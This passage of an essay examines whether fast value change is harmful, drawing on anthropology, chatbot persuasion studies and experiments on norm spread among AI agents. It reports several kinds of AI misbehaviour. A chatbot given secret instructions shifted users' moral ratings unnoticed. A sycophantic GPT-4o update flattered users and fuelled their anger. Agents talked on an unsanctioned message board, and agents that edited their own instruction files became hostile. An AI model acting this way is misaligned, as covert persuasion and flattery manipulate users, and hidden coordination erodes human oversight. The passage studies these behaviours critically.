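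The weak correlations do not refute Toffler entirely. They come from comparing people who lived in the same society at the same time, and they say little about what would happen if everyone's life changed several times faster, as forecasts of AI-driven technology imply. Changes that are harmless one at a time might also wear people down together. But Toffler's claim was that existing evidence already showed the danger, and it showed only a small effect, mostly from unwelcome events. (Whether stress of this kind would make speed bad in itself is a further question.)

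The sociologist William Ogburn had offered another explanation in *Social Change* (1922). He used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the adjustment of the customs and laws that depend on them. American states, for example, took decades to pass compensation laws for workers injured by machines. On his account, the trouble comes from one part of a culture changing faster than another, so a society could reduce it by either speeding up the slower part or slowing down the faster one.

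### Control, coherence and colonial power

The Manus changed far more than the Yir Yoront, and in less time, so they should have suffered more if the rate of change caused most of the harm. The first observer of each community described it inaccurately, so the comparison alone proves little. The two communities also differed in ways that probably mattered more than speed.

One difference between the two cases was how much control people had. Paliau's followers chose most of the New Way, argued about it and set up their council before the government allowed one. The Yir Yoront had no say in how missionaries handed out axes. A man who had once relied on a trading partner he knew now depended on whether a missionary happened to like him. Taylor (1984) argues in *Of acts and axes* that the anxiety Sharp saw was mostly a passing worry about how to get European goods, and that people resolved it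 by seeking a mission of their own. That was also a choice, though they had few alternatives.

Slowness did not help the people of Edward River where they had less choice. After 1967 the Queensland government tried to turn the settlement into an ordinary country town. Officials appointed residents as foremen, councillors and policemen over others, without regard to kinship. Sharp had already seen why this would fail when a white overseer made one man the boss of a mixed group digging post holes. Those who ranked below him in kinship worked, while those who ranked above him slept. By 1975, after 37 years of settlement, residents still did not accept such authority from one another.

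Mead would have stressed that the new pattern was coherent. Paliau offered a plan for houses, marriage, money and government, and a religious story that explained why people should adopt it. The steel axe came with no such plan, but the people of Edward River later supplied much of the missing coherence themselves. Mourners had once abandoned the hut in which someone had died, but they couldn't abandon the permanent houses the government supplied. So they devised a "house opening", with a feast and dances from the old initiation ceremonies, after which another family could move in. This took them years, and no outsider could have designed it for them.

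Colonial power affected both communities. The Australian authorities jailed Paliau more than once and then divided the area he controlled, giving him official authority over only part of it. The Yir Yoront faced worse, including violence that would have been unacceptable at any pace of change. Cattlemen killed about 30 people in a clash in 1864, and from about 1900 others came to abduct workers and shot men and women.

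It may also explain Sharp's gloom. He had seen apathy and despair among Aboriginal people further south, and expected the Yir Yoront to suffer the same once foreign goods had overwhelmed their myths. But those people lived on cattle stations and at the edges of frontier towns, on land that white settlers had taken. The people of Edward River lived on a reserve, where they could still visit and hunt at the places in their myths.

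## AI assistants and the values of their users

The steel axe affected the Yir Yoront's values only indirectly, by changing who had to ask whom for a tool. AI assistants can affect values more directly, because people talk to them about right and wrong. An assistant that persuades its users could speed up value change, while one that agrees with whatever they already think could slow it down. Researchers have found signs of both.

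### A chatbot with secret instructions

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a short conversation could change moral judgments. They recruited 53 young people at the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated each scenario from 1 (not at all immoral) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again.

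In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had secret instructions to shift the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5 and for strictness if the participant had given less, and it took a random side if the rating was exactly 5. In the other four conversations, a second chatbot talked about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios once more. Their average ratings were:

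| Conversation | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

(The first row has only 26 people because the other 21 never gave a rating that led the chatbot to argue for strictness.)

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, so Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed less, with a small overall effect that had disappeared after two weeks.

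The sample was small, young and from one university. A more serious problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway, an effect called regression to the mean. Someone who would usually give the teacher a 7 might give an 8 in a bad mood, and would probably give a lower rating next time even without a chatbot. The neutral conversations in the table cannot rule this out, because they mix high and low first ratings, whose shifts towards the middle would cancel out.

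Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Just after the conversation, the ratings that the chatbot had targeted had changed significantly and neither neutral group had, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, however, the neutral ratings that began above 5 fell, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between them, so the lasting effect of the arguments for leniency is less certain than it appears from the table. The shift towards strictness was larger, but it is based on 26 people.

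The neutral chatbot also never mentioned the scenarios, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about a case for five minutes, which might moderate an extreme judgment by itself.

### Larger experiments on political opinions

Much larger experiments confirm that chatbots can change opinions, at least on politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models try to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults on 707 issues. Chatbots were most persuasive when instructed to offer facts and evidence, which moved opinions by about 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

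*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had researched them in advance. The advantage seems to have come from how fast chatbots write. They replied within a second and wrote about 294 words at a time, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the chatbots write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

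People had little time to check the many claims they received, which bears directly on the argument from speed. Whether they thought the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate. False claims seemed to persuade them about as well as true ones.

But most of the effect had disappeared when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fits Vaisey and Kiley's finding that adults' answers mostly fluctuate around a settled view. It also suggests that two weeks was too short a follow-up for Teng and colleagues to call a change lasting. Few people have only one conversation with an AI system, though, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would preserve the effect or add to it.

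People can also resist persuasion if they know it is being attempted. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers told some participants that a chatbot was designed to persuade them and showed them its exact instructions. The chatbot's estimated effect fell by at least 2 points on each of 60 British policy issues, while a label alone made little difference. How strongly people already feel may matter too. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) examined 336 people's conversations with chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. Moderates seemed the easiest to convince, while some people with extreme views held firmly to them when the chatbot disagreed.

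### Flattery and ordinary advice

In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. People who ask an assistant for advice are more likely to encounter the opposite problem, sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50 percent more than humans did, and users trusted these chatbots more than less flattering ones. Assistants that keep telling people they are right could make existing values harder to change.

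So far, however, the best evidence on ordinary advice suggests that chatbots bring people with opposing leanings closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who started on opposite sides ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. The effect was about the same for moral decisions as for others.

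Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers beforehand what the chatbot would do, and 82 percent predicted that it would drive people further apart. It had a moderating effect instead, most likely because it also mentioned things participants had overlooked. A version told to flatter more had a weaker moderating effect but still did not push people apart, and participants found it less useful.

This is encouraging for deliberation, since an ordinary assistant seems to have been polite but still raised the other side. It also supports the suspicion that some of the movement towards the middle in Hong Kong came from discussion rather than the secret instructions. But choosing how to divide a small sum is not the same as revising a value. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment in which standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes towards four highly divisive political issues.

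### One update and 500 million users

An AI company can change how its assistant talks to everyone at once, whereas missionaries, campaigners and parents usually change other people's values one conversation at a time, each a little differently. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of OpenAI's model GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the stage at which developers shape how a finished model behaves. The newer version moved opinions 3.5 points further. They estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would add slightly less than that.

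Such a change can spread quickly. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If 1% of them raised a moral question in a given week, that would make 5 million conversations. A typical professional canvasser in the 2026 persuasion experiments had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, so it would take 500 such careers to match that week.

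OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. It traces this behaviour partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to reward agreement, and the new signal weakened the main one that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

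By Sunday the fault was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted less than a week from first release to full correction, far less time than any society in the earlier cases took to correct a mistake.

OpenAI could act quickly because it had kept the old version, didn't need anyone else's agreement, and anyone could see the fault by reading a few replies. A subtler change might escape notice for much longer. Suppose an update made people slightly less inclined to look after their ageing parents. Each reply might seem reasonable, and the effect would appear only years later, in surveys or family life. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. At that rate, an effect that took 20 years to appear could come from any of about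 a hundred updates. Restoring the old model also couldn't undo whatever people had already done on the flattering model's advice.

### How an assistant could hold its users back

An assistant that learns what a person values, and then acts and talks accordingly, might slow change without anyone intending it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this. They assume that at any time some set of values suits people's circumstances best. Values are points in a space, so the gap between two sets of values is a distance. In the simplest version, with one user and one assistant, four things happen at each step:

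1. Circumstances drift, so the best values move a distance *v*.
2. The user learns from experience and closes a share *w* of the gap between their own values and the best ones.
3. The assistant keeps a record of the user's values, based on past behaviour, and its influence closes a share *α* of the gap between the user's present values and that record.
4. The assistant updates its record, closing a share *λ* of the gap between the record and the user's present values.

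After a while, everything moves at speed *v* and the gaps stop growing. The record can keep pace only if *λ* times its distance behind the user equals *v*, so it trails the user by *v ÷ λ*. The assistant therefore pulls the user back by *α × v ÷ λ* at each step. To keep up, the user has to learn enough to make up for both this pull and the drift:

*w × lag = v + α × v ÷ λ*

Solving for the lag, the distance between the user's values and the best ones, gives:

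*lag = (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w) × v*

With the paper's default settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1, *w* = 0.05 and *v* = 0.002), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's influence (*α* = 0), the lag would be 0.04, so the assistant doubles it. Tomašev and colleagues use "direct utility" to measure how well the user's values suit the circumstances. At the default setting, it equals exp(−2 × lag²), which is 1 for a perfect fit and approaches 0 as the lag grows.

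The table shows what happens when circumstances change ten times as fast:

| Case | Lag | Direct utility |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Drift ten times faster | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Drift ten times faster, assistant has no influence | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Drift and the assistant's updating (*λ*) ten times faster | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Drift, *α*, *λ* and *w* all ten times faster | 0.08 | 0.99 |

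In the last row, everything speeds up together and the lag returns to 0.08, so only relative speed matters in the model. The fourth row is probably closer to what would happen with AI. Developers can make an assistant update its record as often as they like, but even a perfect record leaves a lag of 0.4, because the user still learns at the old pace. An assistant that gave good advice might raise *w* too, though less for child-rearing norms.

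The assistant's pull can also slow down society. In an extended version of the model, institutions partly follow public opinion, so users who cling to old values slow the change in the circumstances they are trying to keep up with. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". If institutions close 5 percent of the gap between themselves and public opinion at each step, and the other settings stay at their defaults, circumstances change at half their natural speed without the assistant's influence and at a third with it. Someone who thinks values are changing too fast might welcome this.

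Users may not notice that they are falling behind. In the model, people rely on an assistant more when its record matches their values, even if both are out of date, and sycophancy makes a mismatch harder to see. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence when the user lags far behind. This would require knowing which values suit the circumstances, and they concede that in practice the assistant would have to rely on indirect signs.

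That difficulty comes from the model's most important assumption, that a best set of values exists and that moving towards it is an improvement. Under a dictatorship, the most advantageous values might include a willingness to inform on one's neighbours. A person who failed to adopt them would have a large lag in the model, but most people would say that person had integrity. Tomašev and colleagues accept that an assistant could protect people from such a harmful change by holding them to their old values. The formula also leaves out feedback delay, since it assumes that people learn at a steady rate. Everyone in the simulations has an assistant, and nobody is born or dies, so generational replacement plays no part.

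It is also unclear whether real assistants pull people towards their past values. The chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did the opposite on average, although it gave advice on single decisions and did not get to know anyone over years.

### Accidental lock-in

If values fall far enough behind, they could become locked in, meaning that they can no longer change or can change only with great difficulty. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes how this could happen to a whole population. Developers train AI models on what people say, the models repeat it to their users, and the users take it as independent confirmation of what they already thought. The users then express the belief with more confidence, and developers train the next model on what they say.

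In the mathematical version, the outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and the weight each user gives the AI's. If the product is above 1, everyone becomes confident of something false. With 100 users, both weights need only exceed 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. People who check facts for themselves, or models that learn from sources other than people, would counteract this.

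Qiu and colleagues looked for early signs that AI assistants were changing users' values in more than 800,000 conversations with ChatGPT's models over about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the older GPT-3.5. In both groups, the trend turned downward when OpenAI replaced a model version. The researchers call this early evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. People's messages to a chatbot are also an imperfect guide to their values.

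### Deliberate lock-in

A group could also deliberately use AI to keep its values from changing. For example, Christian parents who teach their children at home might want them to go on believing that the Earth is under 10,000 years old. At present this takes constant work, because the parents have to vet books and films, find other lesson plans, and live near families who agree with them. Their children may struggle later without ordinary qualifications, and many meet other ideas when they leave home.

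AI could remove most of these obstacles. It could write thousands of gripping novels that fit the group's beliefs, teach advanced mathematics without ever mentioning evolution, and check every message a child receives. If machines did most of the work and everyone had an income, a lack of qualifications would matter much less. If medicine also kept people alive indefinitely, the elders who set the rules today could still be enforcing them in the year 3000, and younger people with new views would no longer replace them.

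Rapid change elsewhere would give parents more reason to do this. Companies and political movements could use AI to test large numbers of messages to find the ones that best capture a teenager's attention, so parents who feared the outside world would often be right. AI could therefore speed up value change in society at large while stopping it inside closed communities.

Many people care more about a belief at the centre of their lives than about following the evidence in general, although optimists expect that most people, on reflection, would want their beliefs to respond to evidence. A religious believer whose assistant argued against their faith might switch to another. The participants who found extra flattery less useful were deciding how to split or invest money, and they might have felt differently if the subject had been their religion.

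Closed communities could have some value for everyone else. If fast change turned out badly, people outside could compare their results with those of a community that had refused it, as researchers did with the kibbutzim, but the children inside couldn't make that comparison. If an AI system had kept the outside world off television on the kibbutz Baram, parents there might have kept putting their children to bed in another house.

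## Populations of AI agents and their generation time

AI systems can also pass norms to one another, with no person in between. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, already read one another's messages and copy one another's instructions, and developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. If norms spread among agents as they do among people, agents' norms could change much faster than ours, because starting a new agent takes seconds, while raising a child to adulthood takes about twenty years.

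Researchers call this spread and change of norms cultural evolution. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, list three conditions for it (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots):

- Variation: members of the population think or behave differently.
- Transmission: they pass on ideas and behaviour through teaching, imitation or language.
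- Selection: some ideas spread more than others, for example because they are more useful.

Recipes in a village meet all three conditions. Cooks season the same stew differently, children learn from whoever cooks at home, and neighbours ask for the recipe for the stew that ran out first.

### From change per generation to change per year

Generation time is the average interval between one carrier of a norm and the next. It converts change per generation into change per year:

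*change per year = change per generation ÷ generation time in years*

Suppose that each generation moves a norm by one unit, whoever carries it:

| Who passes on the norm | Generation time | Change per year | Time for four generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human parents and children | 25 years | 0.04 units | 100 years |
| Successive AI models | 6 months | 2 units | 2 years |
| Agents that copy instructions or memories | 1 day | 365 units | 4 days |

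If each generation changes by the same amount, the models change 50 times as fast as the humans, and the copying agents change more than 9,000 times as fast.

For people, the generation time in the table is the number of years between a parent's birth and their child's. This suits norms that children learn at home. But people also learn from friends and neighbours, so American opinion on same-sex marriage could change faster than one generation replaced another.

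For AI models, a generation is the time between one release and the next, and norms can pass from one generation to the next through training data. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, defensive character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting.

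When agents copy texts from each other, a generation is the time between one agent adopting a text and a second agent adopting it from the first.

The table assumes that every step goes in the same direction. If the steps go in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the typical distance after *n* steps is only the square root of *n*. In 25 years, humans would take one step, models 50 and copying agents about 9,125. The models would then end up about 7 units from where they started and the agents about 96.

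Selection can keep a population's values moving in one direction. Suppose 1 percent of a population holds a norm, and each holder has 10 percent more successors than each non-holder. The ratio of holders to non-holders starts at 1 to 99 and grows by 10 percent every generation, so holders make up about half the population after 48 generations (1.1⁴⁸ ≈ 97). That takes 1,200 years for humans with 25-year generations, 24 years for models replaced every six months, and 48 days for agents copied once a day.

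### How agents settle on a convention

Agents can agree on a convention quickly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner picked the same letter and losing 50 if not. Agents could see only their own last five encounters and did not know that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly.

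Populations settled on some letters more often than chance would explain, even when individual agents had no preference at the start. In one test, agents running Llama 3.1 could choose only Q or M. They picked M 51 percent of the time in their first encounter, which is consistent with no preference, but 56 percent of the time by their third. The bias came from how they reacted to mismatches. After two mismatches, an agent whose latest partner had picked M chose M 85 percent of the time, but an agent with the same history except with Q and M swapped chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Developers who tested these agents one at a time, without any history, would have missed the bias. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction can even override the preferences that a model shows on its own.

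Ashery and colleagues then took populations that already agreed and added committed agents that always picked the other letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched, much as Chinese districts gave up foot-binding all at once. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 percent was one agent in a population of 48. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 percent.

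*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studied opinions, which are closer to values than letters chosen for points. It measured how strongly the majority view pulled on agents in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the pull was about as strong or slightly stronger, and the agents' own leanings tended to count for less. A large population may therefore be at least as easy to push into a bad opinion as a small one.

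### Selection over several generations

Vallinder and Hughes studied whether agents would become more generous over ten generations. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and met in random pairs. One agent in each pair could give away any amount, and its partner received double. Giving made the group richer but the giver poorer. After 12 rounds the richest six survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

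The models, which are now old, behaved very differently. Agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally became more generous, those running OpenAI's GPT-4o became less so, and those running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable trend. Small differences at the start also seemed to matter. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources in the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two where it did not.

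However, selection may not have caused the increase. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so generosity might have risen even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a control for this. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did hard arithmetic for 25 rounds and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers had the model rewrite a successful agent's instructions for its replacement. One market fined agents for wrong answers. Another ignored mistakes but charged for every token (a word or part of a word) that an agent wrote. In the control group there was no money, and the researchers replaced two random agents each round. The results are averages over ten runs:

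| Group | Correct answers in round 1 | Correct answers in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for writing | 37% | 10% |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% |

The rise in the control group could be due to chance, but it suggests that rewriting alone tended to make the instructions more careful. If so, selection explains only about half of the improvement under fines, but it must explain the collapse under charges, since rewriting seems to have had the opposite effect.

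Nobody paid for wrong answers in that market. Short replies cost little, but agents that skipped the working usually got the sum wrong. Their surviving instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". Selection for one trait can therefore unintentionally change another.

The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know the rules of payment, so none of them learned during the experiment and the population changed only through replacement. It changed within very few generations. The market that charged for writing replaced about two agents a round, equivalent to replacing the whole population two and a half times over 25 rounds. In eight of its ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

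### Moltbook

The largest natural test so far is Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people watch. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted 184,909 agents that had posted or commented by October 6. Weekly activity peaked at about 124,000 agents soon after the launch and later fell by more than 90%.

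Human influence makes activity on Moltbook hard to interpret. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each, so what looks like a shared norm may be one person's instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to use timing to distinguish agents' own behavior from human direction. Agents acting on their own check the site at regular intervals, and a person who tells an agent to post immediately interrupts that pattern.

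Some evidence suggests that Moltbook's agents have norms and defend them. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found recognisable patterns of posting in 130 of 189 communities. On February 9, automated posts about trading a digital token made up 96 percent of everything on the site. In communities devoted to other subjects, 886 posts discussed such spam, and 305 of them complained about it, including some from communities the spam had never reached.

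Feng and colleagues also report that agents drifted away from their stated interests during their first week. The average similarity between agents' posts and their self-descriptions fell from 0.51 to 0.48. But a typical random pairing of one agent's posts with another's description scored 0.49, so even at the start, agents' posts matched their own descriptions only slightly better than they matched another agent's.

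*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), by contrast, found hardly any social influence. The researchers tested whether agents wrote more posts like the ones that had earned upvotes, and saw no more of this tendency than when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post did not make an agent's later posts more like it either. The site's average content settled within days, and individual agents' posts did not shift in a common direction.

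Communities can change even when their members do not. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han et al., 2026) followed 42 communities and found that the differences between their vocabularies grew by about a third. Newcomers joined communities that already suited them, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer, but long-standing agents did not become more alike. This resembles generational replacement among people, except that it took weeks. However, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which measured meaning rather than vocabulary, found that Moltbook's communities were less distinct than those on Reddit, a similar site for humans, and became less distinct towards the end of the study period.

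Moltbook's owners changed the agents' behaviour much faster than the agents changed one another's. Agents regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared their behaviour before and after six changes to the site's instruction files. When a new rule limited what agents could do on their first day, newcomers' activity fell by 88 percent. When the checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by almost half. General advice had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. The agents' flattering tone persisted through all six changes, which suggests that it came from the underlying models.

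Agents may also influence one another without anyone intending it. In August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) describes this as cultural transmission because later agents adopted an earlier agent's beliefs, including a mistaken one.

### Why fast copying need not mean fast value change

The generation-time calculation assumes that each generation changes by the same amount, but a very short generation may change hardly anything. If every copy is identical, selection has no variation to act on, and the norm stays the same even at a million copies a day. *Mind Viruses* (2026) followed four self-spreading texts through chains of 20 agents, each of which could add the text to its own instructions. Most agents that accepted a text copied it exactly. Two of the texts nevertheless changed considerably, while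 the other two stayed close to the original.

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets, also stay fixed between training runs, however many instructions agents exchange. *Emergence World* (2026) describes five simulated worlds of ten agents each that differed only in the models behind the agents. Repeated runs with the same models were broadly alike, so the models seem to have mattered more than anything the agents passed on. But instructions can matter too. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites cases in which agents with permission to edit their own instruction files changed personality and became hostile.

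Developers also decide which models to keep and how to train the next one, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its flattering update. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a dispute over how much protection this control gives. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in 2026 that AI able to evolve could bring about a major evolutionary transition. Maarten Boudry replied that AI was "domesticated, not feral". If Boudry is right, the generation time that matters most for an agent's values is the interval between training runs, which is closer to six months than to a day. Domestication does not guarantee good values, though, because developers under commercial pressure may select for whatever is cheap or popular.

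### Telling drift from quick agreement

A population of agents changes quickly while it settles into agreement, then stops. In the letter-picking experiment, agents kept their convention indefinitely unless something disturbed it, so projecting the speed of the first 15 rounds over a year would greatly overestimate the change. The arithmetic experiment has a similar limit, because a score of 94 percent has little room to rise.

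To show sustained drift, researchers would have to find values still changing in a consistent direction many generations after the population had first settled. They would need to keep the models and any central checklist unchanged, because the effects of a new release could be mistaken for cultural change. They would also need to follow individual agents, to distinguish those that changed from those that joined or left. And they would have to observe choices that require an agent to give something up, because an agent can pick up new words without acting differently.

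Text from a busy site is full of apparent trends, so controls matter. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) sampled Moltbook on a fixed schedule for two months and then shuffled the dates, which should destroy any real trend. Consecutive samples shared more vocabulary than shuffled ones, but several other patterns failed such checks. Much of the similarity between samples disappeared within hours, as one would expect if agents simply moved from topic to topic.

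In experiments so far, agents have reached agreement quickly, selection has had strong effects over a few generations, and agents have sorted to some extent into communities. None of the experiments meets all the conditions for sustained drift in values.

### Whether selection would correct mistakes

Hanson expects digital minds (human-level AI and computer emulations of human brains) to change much faster than people do. He argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that this might be an improvement. He thinks human cultures now change too much from within, differ too little from one another and face too little selection, so harmful norms accumulate. He gives falling birth rates as a likely result.

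Hanson expects digital minds to face much stronger selection. Their makers could copy them faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall to subsistence level unless regulation prevented it. Groups with bad norms could then succumb to poverty or war, as human groups did a few centuries ago. He is less sure how much variety there would be, because cheap communication would push digital minds towards a single culture, but different groups might also manage the transition to AI in different ways. He worries that strict human control would keep digital minds from forming their own cultures and prolong the drift.

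If he is right, correction would speed up along with change, contrary to a premise of the argument from speed. But this kind of correction works by ruining whoever holds the wrong norms. It also favours whatever survives, which in Pilgrim and colleagues' second market was an agent that gave wrong answers cheaply.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that cultural selection has been fairly good for humans until now because culture depended on people to create it, pass it on and live by it. Practices that badly harmed a community tended to disappear along with it, much as in Hayek's account of customs. This protection was imperfect, but it limited how destructive a culture could become. If AI systems take over the creation and spread of culture, an ideology could ruin its human followers and still spread without them.

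They treat speed as a separate danger that would remain even if culture still had to appeal to people. People have slowly learned to be wary of spam and online propaganda, but if AI kept finding new ways to exploit human weaknesses, people would have less time to learn to resist each one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is a weakness because people who still held some power might notice their losses and interrupt the process. But they would have to notice early, since Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss to become effectively irreversible.

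Hanson and Kulveit et al. could both be right about selection. Digital minds might quickly abandon norms that harmed them, but a norm that harmed human children could last much longer, because the agents spreading it would not suffer for it and the damage would still take 20 years to appear.

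## Whether speed is objectionable in itself

Digital minds might one day revise their values as much in a week as people do in a century. It is hard to judge from history whether that pace would be wrong in itself, because fast changes in the past also differed from slow ones in who decided, who suffered and what people knew. Imagining two societies that differ only in how fast their values change can separate speed from these other factors.

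People in two hypothetical societies begin by believing that grown children owe their parents obedience for life, and end by believing that they owe them affection and help, but not obedience. Both societies go through the same ten steps, and the same reasons persuade people at each step. The slow society takes 200 years, or 20 years a step, while the fast one takes ten years, or one year a step. Anyone who prefers the slow society can't be objecting to the new values, since both societies end up with them.

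### Removing the complaints one at a time

The fast society has less time to argue, but its members could argue more often. If the average adult in the slow society spends five hours a year on the question for 200 years, the total is 1,000 hours. Adults in the fast society can match this with 100 hours a year for ten years, or about two hours a week. Experience is harder to match because the effects of a norm take time to appear. The fast society can know how children turn out under the new norm only if others adopted it first, so in this example both societies have a neighbour that did so long ago.

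The fast society has the advantage on consent. Most of the people who take its last step also took the first, and could agree to every step in between. In the slow society, nobody who takes the first step lives to accept the last, and later generations mostly accept what they grew up with. To make the two societies equal in this respect, we can assume that everyone in both freely accepts each step they live through.

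The fast society can also go back more easily. After ten years, most adults still remember how to run a household in which grown children obey, but after 200 years nobody does. A fast change is harder to reverse only if people also do something drastic, such as destroying records or signing contracts they can't break, so we will assume that neither society does.

If each step makes everyone alive unhappy for a month, both societies go through ten unhappy months. But a person who lives for 80 years in the slow society experiences about four of them, while many people in the fast society experience all ten. The evidence for future shock was weak, so this harm may be small, and it disappears if people in both societies welcome each step. Finally, rapid change may help officials and companies that can act before others have organised, so we will assume that no group gains power in either society.

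One complaint might remain. A woman of 60 in the fast society obeyed her mother until she was 50 and expected her own daughter to obey her. She now agrees that she has no right to this, but is still sorry to lose it. Part of her complaint is about fairness, since she kept her side of a bargain that ended before she could benefit. Her neighbours could make up for that by helping her in old age, but she might still miss the old age she had expected, one like her mother's.

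### The instrumental view

According to the instrumental view, speed is bad only because of what it leads to. When change is fast, people miss errors, leave others out of the decision, take steps they cannot undo, have a harder time adjusting, or let the powerful gain an advantage. On this view, the woman's regret is a difficulty of adjusting like any other, and if someone could remove it, nothing would be wrong with the fast society.

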